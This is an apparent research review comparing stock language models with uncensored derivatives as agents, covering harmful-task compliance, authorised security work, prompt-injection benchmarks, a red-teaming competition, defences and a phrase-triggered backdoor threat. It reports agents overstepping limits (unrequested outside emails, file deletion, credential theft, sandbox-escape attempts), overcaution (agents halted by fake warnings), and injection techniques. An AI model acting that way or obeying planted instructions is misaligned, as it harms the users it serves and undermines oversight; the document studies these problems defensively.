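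Gupta and colleagues tried to disable refusals in their five models and compared the tool calls before and after. The intervention worked best in Command R, where chat refusals fell from 68% to 33% and forbidden calls rose from 12% to 18% of harmful requests. In Mistral 7B, chat refusals fell from 49% to 33% but forbidden calls barely changed. In Llama 3.1 70B, forbidden calls fell from 45% to 36%, largely because the altered model used tools less. Qwen and Gemma refused more in chat after the intervention, and Gemma stopped producing usable output with tools, so neither is a good proxy for an uncensored model.

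A larger paired test, *ToolAlignBench* by Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), ran each model 640 times without any harmful requests. The agents had to summarise and log confidential company documents, half of which revealed wrongdoing, such as a firm distributing expired medicine. The researchers counted unrequested actions, including emailing outsiders and exporting, altering or deleting files.

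When given documents that revealed wrongdoing, the stock Gemma 3 12B contacted outsiders in 43% of runs and its derivative did so in 7%. For Mistral Small 24B, the rate fell from 28% to 0.3%. Unrequested actions of all kinds also became less common in both derivatives, but they became more common in the derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B (from 62% to 86%) and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (from 53% to 64%). Employers and the public might disagree about whether an agent should ever email a regulator unprompted. These changes don't measure how readily the derivatives would follow a malicious instruction. Two of the four derivatives come from Dolphin, a family of retrained models, so their other training may account for some of the difference.

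Editing a model's weights can change it in other ways too. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had stock and abliterated versions of two models predict whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. The stock models made 10,800 predictions and never refused. The edited versions still decided differently, with one becoming less confident and the other more so. Part of any difference between a stock model and its derivative on harmful tasks may therefore be unrelated to refusals, like the changes in skill that David and Gervais found.

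### What counts as success

These comparisons all depend on how the researchers define success. In the bribery task, Lermen and colleagues checked that the money had reached the senator's wallet and also required the agent to report success. For some other tasks, the agent's own report was the only evidence. An agent that reported success after sending a weak blackmail email would score the same as one that sent a frightening email. If removing refusals made a model more likely to claim success, its score would rise without any increase in harm.

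Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by using a program with fixed rules to check tool calls for specific features, such as a request for protected health data or a missing approval. The rules raised a false alarm on only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. But the researchers did not execute the calls, so a forbidden request for a patient's record counted even if the agent had invented the patient's number.

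Judge models can assess tasks that are too open-ended for fixed rules, though less consistently. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) compared how judges from different developers rated the same agents' answers. GPT-4o rated 78% of them harmful and Gemini 79%, but the two judges agreed closely on only five of seven open models and moderately on the other two. The study also reports a harm rate of 100% for Mistral 7B once it had called a tool, but this is based on 23 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

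Counting attempts instead of completed harms can double the apparent danger. In Yu and colleagues' bank experiment, Llama attempted a violation on 82% of the arithmetic requests but completed one on only 41% when the researchers let the transfers through. A comparison of a stock model with its derivative has to use the same measure for both.

Simulated tools also usually lack the obstacles an agent would face in real use. A simulated mailbox has no spam filter, and the recipient replies from a script. Completing a simulated task is therefore stronger evidence that an agent is willing to try than that it would succeed against real people. In Lermen and colleagues' experiment, the senator was scripted to answer the email, but a real senator might ignore it or call the police. To estimate the extra harm from an uncensored agent, researchers would need to run it and the stock version against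 targets that can defend themselves.

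## Experiments on permitted work

An uncensored derivative can do legitimate agent work better or worse than its stock model. When it does better, the loss of refusals explains less of the improvement than one might infer from the success rates.

Removing safety tuning seems to have little effect on everyday office tasks. Lermen and colleagues' uncensored Llama 3.1 agents completed slightly fewer permitted tasks than the stock versions, and the drop could easily be due to chance. A benefit seems more likely in security work, since stock models refused defenders' requests during a real incident.

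### Thirty authorised security tasks

David and Gervais wrote 30 tasks, six of each of five kinds: locating a planted defect, checking whether an attacker could reach it, showing that it could be triggered, confirming that a corrected version was safe, and writing a report for whoever had to fix it. A program judged each run by fixed rules, so an agent could not pass just by claiming success.

They ran every task five times with each of four stock models and one derivative of each, or 150 runs per model. Two extra sets of runs with the larger Gemma model, described below, bring the total to 1,500. They scored success and also how well each agent supported its findings. An agent earned one point each for opening the right file, naming that file, naming the right function or variable, naming the kind of defect, and citing evidence from the code.

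| Model | Stock: success | Derivative: success | Derivative: runs with an unsafe action | Stock: evidence (of 5) | Derivative: evidence (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0% | 3.27 | 3.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 5.3% | 1.64 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 2.80 | 0.21 |

The Gemma derivatives succeeded 21 and 16 times, while the stock versions succeeded once in total. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, even after accounting for the tendency of five runs of the same task to turn out alike (p = 0.02 for the larger model and 0.03 for the smaller). The Qwen difference, eight successes against three, could easily be due to chance.

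None of these agents was much use to a defender. Even the best derivative failed six in every seven runs. No version of Gemma showed that a defect could be triggered or confirmed that a fix worked, so all the derivatives' gains came from the other three kinds of task.

### Why refusals do not explain the Gemma result

David and Gervais found no refusals from either version in the 31B runs, and no sign that the model had silently withheld a step, so refusals do not seem to explain why stock Gemma did worse. The stock model usually went wrong later, when it had to state what it had found. In one run it opened the right file and wrote a plausible report, but blamed a function called read_user_file when the defect was in open_user_file. The derivative named the right function. Across all the runs, the derivative named the expected function or variable 81% of the time, compared with 41% for the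 stock model.

In one of the extra sets of 150 runs, David and Gervais told the stock model that the work was authorised, and it succeeded in none of them. Three other wordings of the authorisation, tried on a smaller set of tasks, also produced no successes. In the other extra set, a prompt designed to suppress refusals produced one success, the same number as with no special prompt. If the model had been holding back because of the nature of the work, the authorisation should have helped.

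The strongest evidence comes from 800 control runs on ordinary programming tasks, which a model has no reason to refuse. Each model attempted 12 everyday jobs, such as finding a mistake in a branch condition, and eight short repair exercises modelled on standard coding tests.

| Model | Everyday jobs: stock | Everyday jobs: derivative | Repair exercises: stock | Repair exercises: derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
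| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 40% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0% | 51.7% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

David and Gervais had set four conditions for attributing a gap to safety tuning's effect on security work. The derivative had to succeed more often, the stock model had to refuse or hold back more, the losses had to occur at steps specific to security, and there had to be no comparable gap on ordinary coding. Gemma's results don't meet the last condition, because the gap is even wider on ordinary coding. They therefore treat the gap as a general difference in how well the two versions worked in this harness.

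Stock Gemma's score of zero on short repair exercises is also hard to believe for a 31-billion-parameter model released in 2026, and something about how it ran in this harness was probably the cause. In an earlier, stricter version of the harness, the stock model failed to use the tools properly in every one of 50 runs on a ten-task subset, mostly because it listed the same files repeatedly or sent malformed calls. The derivative had this problem in one run of 50. David and Gervais then made the harness more forgiving, and the stock model's tool failures disappeared, but it still completed none of the 50 runs. The derivative went from five successes to ten.

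It is unclear why a derivative would handle tools better than its parent. One possible explanation is that the parent's habit of refusing carries over into ordinary tool use. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) offers some support, since showing agents examples of refusals beforehand made them less willing to call tools for legitimate requests. The average loss was only two to four percentage points on two tests, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 20 points on one of them. This explanation doesn't fit Gemma very well, because stock Gemma called tools readily enough but got the calls wrong.

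### When refusals are the obstacle

Refusals clearly interfered with the work in a different experiment. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic examples of vulnerable code to train software that detects vulnerabilities. They asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to introduce one well-known database weakness into safe Python code. The code came from two collections, one of longer web applications and one of short functions. The researchers repeated every request three times.

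| Model size | Code | Stock: refused | Stock: succeeded | Derivative: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Web applications | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3B | Short functions | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7B | Web applications | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7B | Short functions | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14B | Web applications | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14B | Short functions | 100% | 0% | 97% |

The derivatives refused almost nothing, so their success rates are close to a direct measure of ability. The 14B derivative nearly always succeeded, an ability that the stock model's refusals had completely hidden. Someone who tested only the stock model could not have told whether it was able to do the task.

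Removing refusals did not help the smallest model, because it had rarely refused before. It often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the function. The small declines in its success rate are within the variation between runs.

The 7B model's results on web applications fit the earlier formula closely. The stock model answered 16 of 60 requests and succeeded in 13, which is 81% of the requests it accepted and 22% of the total. The derivative accepted every request and succeeded in 90%. The requests that the stock model refused were therefore no harder than the ones it accepted, although 16 answers is a small sample. The stock model refused only 5% of requests about short functions, so a firm that tested it on those alone would not have expected it to refuse nearly three quarters of requests for larger programs.

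Carleo and colleagues tested single replies, not agents, and only one weakness in one family of models. They also discarded any derivative that failed a check for coherent output, which someone who downloads a derivative may not do. Their results can't be applied directly to agents. David and Gervais's derivative of a Qwen2.5-Coder model, also 7B, succeeded in only 2% of its runs. The two studies used different derivatives and different tasks, and rewriting one piece of code is a much smaller job than investigating a defect over many steps.

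The two experiments suggest that an honest operator would benefit from an uncensored model only when the stock model refuses a good part of the work but is able to do it. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B met both conditions. Gemma 4 31B refused none of the security tasks, so its derivative's improvement came from something other than fewer refusals.

### Damage to tool use

The Llama derivative is the clearest case of harm to an agent's skills. David and Gervais labelled 124 of its 150 security runs as tool failures, compared with 35 for the stock version. Its evidence score fell almost to zero on security tasks and just as far on everyday programming tasks, from 2.72 to 0.23, so the derivative had become bad at using this harness for any purpose.

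The failure labels are fairly rough. When two AI reviewers independently relabelled a sample of Gemma runs, each matched the original labels less than half the time, although they always agreed with each other about refusals. The finding that Gemma didn't refuse is therefore more reliable than the exact count of tool failures. Still, the Llama collapse also appears in the evidence score, which a program calculated separately.

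An operator probably wouldn't notice this kind of damage from the usual benchmark scores. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested general knowledge with 1,000 multiple-choice questions before and after removing refusals from six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. No score moved by more than 2.1 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 65.7% to 66.2%. This was a different altered copy from the one that failed as an agent, but the test would be a poor warning of failures in agent work anyway, because the model only has to answer with one letter.

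Tasks with several steps are more sensitive to the removal of safety tuning. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested nine derivatives of three small models. General-knowledge scores changed by less than two points, while changes in scores on school mathematics problems ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8. Both extremes came from derivatives of Yi-1.5-9B, whose stock version solved 71% of the problems, compared with 72% for one derivative and 52% for the other. Young ran each test only once, but the choice of questions can't explain a drop as large as 19 points.

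A small loss of reliability can do more damage in an agent than in a quiz, because the agent has to get a whole series of calls right. Suppose a task takes 20 tool calls and any bad call ruins it. A model whose calls are valid 99% of the time will complete the task 82% of the time, but at 95% it will complete it only 36% of the time. A good harness lets the model correct malformed calls, so the real drop is usually smaller, but a model can still become a poor agent this way without losing any knowledge.

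Retraining a model can also harm its tool use, even when the developer isn't trying to change its refusals. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) examines small models retrained on public data. In 255 of the 374 requests that a retrained model answered without calling a tool, its reply stated that it had no access to the tool it had just received. Some uncensored models are also made by retraining on public data, so an operator has to test their tool use too.

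### Unsafe actions on permitted tasks

David and Gervais counted an action as unsafe if the agent tried to leave the sandbox, reach an outside system or remove secrets from the task. They also counted attack instructions that someone else could reuse. None of the tasks required any of this, so the counts are evidence about the risk that an agent will do damage nobody requested.

The derivative of Gemma 4 26B took an unsafe action in eight of its 150 runs, and the stock version in none. This is only weak evidence that removing safety tuning increases unrequested harm, because each task ran five times and all eight cases could have come from two tasks. The stock model also had an evidence score of just 1.64, which means that it often did too little work to have much chance of breaking a rule.

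For Llama, David and Gervais report the derivative's rate (five runs in 150) but not the stock model's, so readers can't tell whether the alteration made a difference. Neither the Gemma 4 31B derivative nor the Qwen derivative took any unsafe actions, and the Gemma derivative had the most successes of any model in the study. An operator can't assume that an uncensored model will be reckless on permitted work, but these results don't justify relaxing the sandbox.

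### Why a derivative is an imperfect control

All these comparisons treat the derivative as the stock model minus its refusals. Ideally, researchers would compare the stock model with a version that had gone through the same training without the safety part. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, explain why researchers use derivatives instead. A model that has only been pretrained often can't hold a coherent conversation, and developers rarely release the "helpful-only" versions they train for internal use. Even those versions may have had some safety training.

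Yoon and colleagues compared four large stock models with their derivatives in chat, using harmless requests chosen to provoke over-refusal. A judge model picked the more helpful of each pair of answers. Differences in refusal explained most of the differences in helpfulness on the requests closest to the borderline. They explained much less on the other two sets, and when both versions complied, the judge's choice depended mainly on how practical and thorough the answers were.

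Removing refusals did not make the answers more helpful overall. In a check on three of the four pairs, the stock models had a win rate of about 68% in English, and a second judge model gave nearly the same figure. Safety tuning may have taught the stock models useful habits, or the editing may have damaged the derivatives. Comparing a stock model with its derivative can't distinguish these explanations.

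Yoon and colleagues therefore trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same material, except that one received 20,000 safety examples where the other received 20,000 ordinary instructions. In English, the copy without safety training had a win rate of 58% against the other copy, and the derivative of the much larger Qwen3 32B had a win rate of 57% against its stock version. In Chinese, the win rates were 42% and 56% respectively, a gap that Yoon and colleagues attribute to the original developer's heavier safety training in Chinese. The agreement in English is some evidence that derivatives make good controls, but it is a loose check because the two pairs differed in size and in safety training.

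The editing changes more than refusal. In Fafuła's stock-market experiment, which contained nothing to refuse, the Gemma derivative predicted a rise 12 percentage points more often than its parent, and the Qwen derivative 7 points more often. Neither derivative forecast better than its parent. Both still followed the required answer format perfectly, so a test of format alone would not have revealed this shift.

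The side effects of removing refusals do not seem to be due only to the size of the edit. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested this with a quite different ability, detecting a concept planted in the model's internal activity. Removing refusals improved detection in all five models tested, by as much as 58 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B, whereas a random edit of the same size mostly made no improvement. Refusal seems to be linked to other behaviour in the weights, which makes it difficult to remove without affecting that behaviour too.

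Other differences arise when people package a model. Many publishers quantise their models, storing the weights less precisely so that they fit on cheaper hardware. In an early trial, Fafuła compared a stock model with a derivative quantised by different software, and the results suggested that removing refusals made a model express less doubt. When he repeated the comparison with unquantised models, the Gemma derivative reported slightly lower confidence than its parent.

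The template, the file that arranges instructions and messages into the format a model learned in training, can also cause problems. Fafuła's Gemma derivative came with an outdated template that garbled the standing instructions. He found the fault by checking the exact text each model had received, then discarded the whole set of runs and repeated it with the stock model's template. Without that check, he would have attributed the effects of a formatting error to the loss of refusals.

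David and Gervais were aware of these problems and call their derivatives "empirical probes" instead of clean controls. They kept the harness and settings the same within each pair, and matched the level of quantisation where they could. But the quantised copies of the stock and uncensored Gemma 4 26B came from different publishers, and a mismatch in quantisation or templates could produce the kind of tool-call problems that stock Gemma had. They recorded the template and a digital fingerprint of the model file for every run so other researchers could investigate.

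Chance also affects how a derivative turns out. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared derivatives made in the same way from the same model and measured how often they still refused harmful requests. The difference in refusal rate between two such derivatives had a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points, so a gap of up to about 26 points could be due to chance. The study measured refusals, not skill with tools, but Young's two very different Yi derivatives suggest that skill can vary widely too. David and Gervais tested only one derivative of each model, so another derivative of Llama 3.1 8B might use tools well.

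A more convincing experiment would test several derivatives of each stock model, along with copies given random weight edits of the same size, all with the same template and quantisation. It would first confirm that the stock model could do ordinary work in the harness. This would still measure only the effect of removing refusals after training, which may differ from the effect of never training them in. To measure the second effect for a released model, its developer would have to train a matching model without the safety data, because that data is rarely public.

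## Experiments on hijacking

No published experiment appears to have tested a stock model and its uncensored derivative against the same planted instructions. Many people assume that an uncensored agent is easier to hijack, because a model that never refuses its user won't refuse a stranger's instructions in an email either. Tests of stock models suggest that explicit refusals stop very few hijackings, so losing them may matter less than people expect. But a model can also resist a hijacking without openly refusing, and nobody seems to have measured whether uncensored derivatives still do this.

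### Refusing a request and recognising its source

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to summarise a folder of supplier contracts. In one contract, the supplier has added a paragraph instructing any AI system that reads it to change the payment details in the company's accounts. The harness adds the contract to the model's input, after the manager's request. If the agent has access to the accounts, it may write the summary and also change the payment details. The supplier never contacted the agent directly, and the manager may see only the finished summary.

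The agent could avoid this mistake by judging the change harmful, or by recognising that instructions in a supplier's contract carry no authority. Recognising the source of the instruction is the more reliable defence, because changing payment details is routine office work that the manager might well request.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for these attacks, describes a run in which GPT-4o-mini had to remove weak cryptography from a software project. The output of its first command included a fake notice that demanded a security review before any changes. The agent read the stored cloud credentials, copied them into a project file and went back to the cryptography. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing documentation when it found a planted request for remote access in a sample file. It called the request a manipulation attempt and carried on with its work.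 It said that the request broke a security rule and had nothing to do with the task, so both kinds of judgement may have helped it resist the attack.

### Nineteen stock models

Nguyen and colleagues gave their agents 40 computer tasks, such as fixing bugs, setting up software and organising files. They wrote 56 malicious instructions and planted them wherever an agent might read them, including in files, filenames and command output. Some were to approve every pending code change, give a service account administrator rights or install a package from an unknown source. The agents worked in sealed containers and could run any shell command, one at a time.

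The researchers tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs, 26,220 of them without added defences. In the undefended runs, a judge model classified the agent as having acted on the planted instruction 19.6% of the time, averaged across models. Fixed checks for concrete evidence, such as stolen files or altered credentials, gave an average of 15.4%.

By the judge's count, the rates ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Sonnet's figure is misleading because many of its runs hit a spending limit and stopped early. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano had the next lowest rate, 8.4%.

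Explicit refusals were rare in every model, at 1.0% of runs or fewer. The table gives the results for the seven open-weight models.

| Stock model | Hijacked | Refused | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 0.0% | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 36.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.7% | 0.7% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
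| Gemma 3 27B | 13.8% | 0.4% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4% | 0.2% | 65.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.9% | 0.2% | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 0.2% | 67.5% | 63.1% |

These seven models averaged about 20%, and the 12 proprietary ones about 19%. Better models weren't consistently safer either. GPT-5 acted on the planted instruction in 26.3% of runs, often because it mistook the instruction for a legitimate step in the job. It also completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would rarely have noticed a problem.

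The rates also depend on the harness. When the researchers repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models and tasks in two commercial coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22% worked again. The INFUSE figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a real agent will fail.

### What the rarity of refusals can show

Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of harmful requests when Rodríguez and colleagues tested it in chat. It never refused in the 1,850 undefended runs of INFUSE, so uncensoring it could not have removed any explicit refusals there. Gemma 3 12B refused in 0.7% of runs. If every refusal had become a hijacking, its hijacking rate would have risen from 18.7% to 19.4%.

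This is the best available reason to doubt the common claim, but it assumes that safety tuning works only through open refusals. An agent can also reject a planted instruction by ignoring it and continuing with the user's task. Nguyen and colleagues counted an agent as not hijacked if it noticed the instruction and didn't act on it. If safety tuning makes agents more likely to ignore planted instructions, removing the tuning could cause more hijackings than expected from the refusal count.

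Human reviewers found more of this behaviour than the refusal count implies. In a sample of 211 runs, they judged that the agent complied in 60, recognised the instruction as illegitimate and did not act on it in 34 (16%), and was unaffected in 117. The recognition rate across the whole benchmark could be much lower, because the sample included runs with added defences and deliberately overrepresented cases on which AI judges disagreed.

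The reviewers also found that the main judge model had missed 24 of the 60 hijackings, so its average of 19.6% may be too low.

In an earlier set of 37,836 runs, the judge labelled only 100 as explicit refusals, and the agent failed to complete the user's task in 98 of them. Some agents stopped because of an ordinary software error or missing permissions, and others believed a fake rule that the attacker had planted. The agent explicitly recognised the attack in 14 of the runs that the researchers reviewed, but it failed to finish the user's task in all 14. Thirteen of those runs were from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose spending limit may have contributed to the failures.

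An agent can also have a low hijacking rate because it is reluctant to do anything. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo, an older benchmark with simulated banking, travel and office tools. No attack succeeded under the standard instructions, but the agent often put off financial actions when it lacked details. The researchers had to tell it that it had enough information to act before they could test its resistance properly.

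A comparison of stock and uncensored models could go wrong in the same way. A derivative that kept garbling its tool calls would fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's, so it would look safer than its parent. A derivative that asked fewer questions might look more vulnerable even if it was just as good at recognising planted instructions. Researchers would need to measure how often each version completes its normal work and how often it attempts the attacker's task, even when it gets the details wrong.

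Such a test is feasible because the INFUSE code is public. About 1,100 independent runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a rise in the hijacking rate from 20% to 25%. Some of the planted instructions should request flagrant crimes, because refusals are most likely to matter in those cases.

### The public competition

The INFUSE attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can revise an attack after seeing how the agent responds. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition that allowed this. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply showed no sign of it.

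Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count each attempt separately, so a model with a low rate can still fail in many scenarios. Participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The rules favoured the attackers in some respects. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off their guard models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The researchers also turned off most models' reasoning modes, which may have made the agents easier to hijack. In later tests with a set of successful attacks, 35% worked on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% worked with it.

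The competition gives another reason to doubt that refusals offer much protection. Its designers chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an agent that was checking email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. This could cost the user a lot of money, but developers are unlikely to train a model to refuse a request to mark an email as read.

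Some attacks did target the model's caution. Among the 27 strategies the researchers identified, telling the agent to suppress its critical or safety-related thoughts had one of the three highest success rates, at 4.1%, which hints that caution sometimes hinders attackers. However, planting fake reasoning for the agent to adopt worked slightly better, at 4.3%, and doesn't depend on switching off a refusal.

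The four open-weight models, none of them an uncensored derivative, were generally easier to hijack than the Claude and GPT models. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks to see whether they carried over between models. Of these, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. None of the attacks developed against Qwen worked on Opus, while those that had succeeded against Opus worked on every other model in the competition at least 44% of the time.

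NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that the differences between models did not consistently follow their capability. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more. If they are right, changing the training could change how easily an agent is hijacked, but the competition can't show whether removing refusals would do so.

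### Open-weight models from China

In 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on measures that included resistance to hijacking. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

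R1-0528 also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. This doesn't establish that weak refusals make an agent easier to hijack, because the models come from different developers and differ in many other ways. A developer that puts less work into refusals may also put less into resisting planted instructions, so both weaknesses could appear in the same model without one causing the other.

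The announcement also has a political slant, since it includes a statement by the Commerce Secretary that American AI dominates. The measurements may still be right, but the slant is a reason to want independent tests. The competition partly supports the measurements, because DeepSeek V3.1 was in the more vulnerable group there too.

CAISI's results are also a year old. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran a standard set of fixed attacks against the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro with no added defences, and fewer than 10% succeeded. Adaptive attacks are a harder test. *IterInject* (2026) used feedback from failed attempts to improve its planted instructions, and tested them on stock models from four Chinese developers. On one benchmark, the original attacks almost never worked, but the improved ones succeeded 90% of the time against DeepSeek, 65% against Qwen, 45% against MiniMax and 33% against GLM.

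An operator worried about hijacking should therefore pay close attention to which model an uncensored derivative comes from, because unmodified models already differ by more than 50 percentage points under the same kind of attack.

### Hints from altered models

Two experiments on derivatives tested abilities that might help an agent recognise planted text, with opposite results. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, researchers wrote the beginning of a model's answer and later asked whether the model had intended to write it. Stock models answered yes more often about their own text than about planted text. After the researchers removed refusals from six models, this difference almost disappeared.

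Random edits to the models reproduce part of the result. In Qwen3 14B, a random edit narrowed the gap about as much as removing refusals did, but in Gemma 3 27B it left a gap of 17.6 percentage points, compared with 2.4 after removing refusals. The planted text was also designed to start a harmful answer. A stock model may deny writing such text because it normally wouldn't write it, and this applies less to an uncensored model. The loss may therefore reflect changed expectations about the model's own behaviour more than a weaker general ability to recognise where text came from.

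In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing refusals made models better at detecting concepts that researchers had planted in their internal activity. This result is even further from hijacking, because an attacker who writes an email can't plant anything there directly. Keluskar and colleagues tested something closer to hijacking: their agents read incriminating company documents and then took actions nobody had requested. The derivatives took fewer such actions in two model families and more in two others, but the documents contained no planted instructions.

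Training a model to resist hijacking can work. Nguyen and colleagues compared two Llama models with their Meta-SecAlign versions, whose developers had trained them to resist planted instructions. The training cut the hijacking rate from 25.8% to 11.5% in the 8B model and from 29.6% to 7.8% in the 70B model. But training of this kind backfired in Li and Zhao's case of unauthorised account deletions, so it may not help with every attack.

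The competition also included a 70B SecAlign model, one of the open-weight models, which people generally found easier to hijack. Resistance to fixed attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model resists people who keep trying new ones. It is also unclear how much of this resistance would remain if someone removed the model's refusals.

### Planted warnings that stop legitimate work

An attacker can also exploit an agent's caution. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) planted fake compliance notices in material that agents had to read during ordinary tasks. Each notice ordered the agent not to publish, send or otherwise act on an item. The notices came from an unverified outside source and the official records showed no restriction, so the right response was to check the records and continue.

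Xiao used 51 pairs of tasks that were identical except that one task in each pair contained a fake notice. He counted the pairs in which an agent completed only the task without the notice, then repeated the test with an added instruction to put caution first.

| Stock model | Stopped by the fake notice | Stopped when told to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
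| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Gemini completed 96% of the clean tasks with or without the extra instruction. An operator who tested only ordinary work would have thought the added caution had no drawbacks.

The extra caution came from a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that safety tuning causes the problem or that removing it would help. An uncensored agent might be harder to stop with a fake warning, but it might also ignore a real one, which could be much worse if the document is evidence in a lawsuit.

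In a smaller test with seven tasks, Xiao gave the agents documents under a genuine legal hold. DeepSeek V4 Pro always stopped when the document contained an emphatic warning, but always went ahead when it only stated the facts of the case. GPT-5.4 and Gemini showed the same tendency, but their differences could be due to chance. The pattern did not hold consistently in a second set of tasks. In at least some settings, then, an agent's caution depends more on alarming words than on the actual risk.

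Agents completed many more of the 15 document tasks with fake notices when told to check a warning against official records before stopping. Completion rose from 13% under the cautious prompt to 100% for Gemini, from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. The test harness supplied accurate labels showing where each record came from. A real operator would have to produce such labels and stop attackers from forging them.

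### Defences against planted instructions

Nguyen and colleagues tested defences on five models, using tasks on which attacks succeeded unusually often. Without defences, attacks on these tasks succeeded 58.2% of the time, about three times the average for the whole benchmark.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Telling the agent to follow only the original task, with a reminder after every step | 14.3% |
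| Marking outside content as untrusted | 25.7% |
| Rewriting outside content in neutral language | 41.9% |
| Qwen's guard model | 43.8% |
| Meta's Llama Guard | 44.0% |

The instructions to the agent worked best. As a side effect, they raised the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed by 42 percentage points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's share by 17. The researchers did not run every defence on exactly the same tasks, so small differences in the table mean little.

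This defence depends on the model giving the operator's instructions priority over whatever it reads later. An uncensored derivative may still do that, but the operator would have to test whether it does. A guard model works the same way whichever model it protects.

The two guard models did poorly, probably because their developers built them to catch harmful chat. A planted instruction to change a configuration file doesn't look much like hate speech or a recipe for a weapon. A guard built to detect planted instructions can do better, but it can also disrupt the agent's ordinary work. In *AutoDojo*, one called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the guard still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had with no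 guard.

Nguyen and colleagues adapted two outer controls that check each command against rules derived from the user's request. Neither measurably reduced hijackings, and one cut the share of tasks completed by about two thirds or more in three of four models. These agents did everything through a single tool that could run any shell command, which makes it hard to write narrow permissions. Banning email, for example, is much easier when email is a separate tool. The judge could also count an agent as hijacked for trying to follow a planted instruction, so some recorded hijackings may have been attempts that the controls blocked.

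Operators can also reduce the risk by giving more specific instructions. *AutoDojo* sorted banking tasks by how much the user left the agent to decide. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of the most open-ended tasks and 13.9% of the fully specified ones. When a user names the recipient and the amount, the agent has fewer decisions about the payment that a stranger's text could influence.

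### Weights from a stranger

Someone who downloads an uncensored derivative also has to trust whoever modified it. In both INFUSE and the competition, attackers could only plant text for the agent to read, not tamper with the model's weights. Neither therefore measures how often people publish derivatives with hidden behaviour, or how well operators detect them.

A dishonest publisher would be in a stronger position than any of these attackers. The publisher could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then to treat the surrounding text as an order. If the purchasing manager's agent ran on this model, the publisher could send a contract containing the phrase. The agent might pass every standard hijacking test, because none of the tests would include the phrase.

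The SecAlign results show that further training can greatly change how a model responds to planted instructions. Training a model to follow such instructions could presumably make an agent easier to hijack, perhaps only in circumstances the publisher chose. The results make this risk plausible, but they are not evidence that anyone has trained a model this way.

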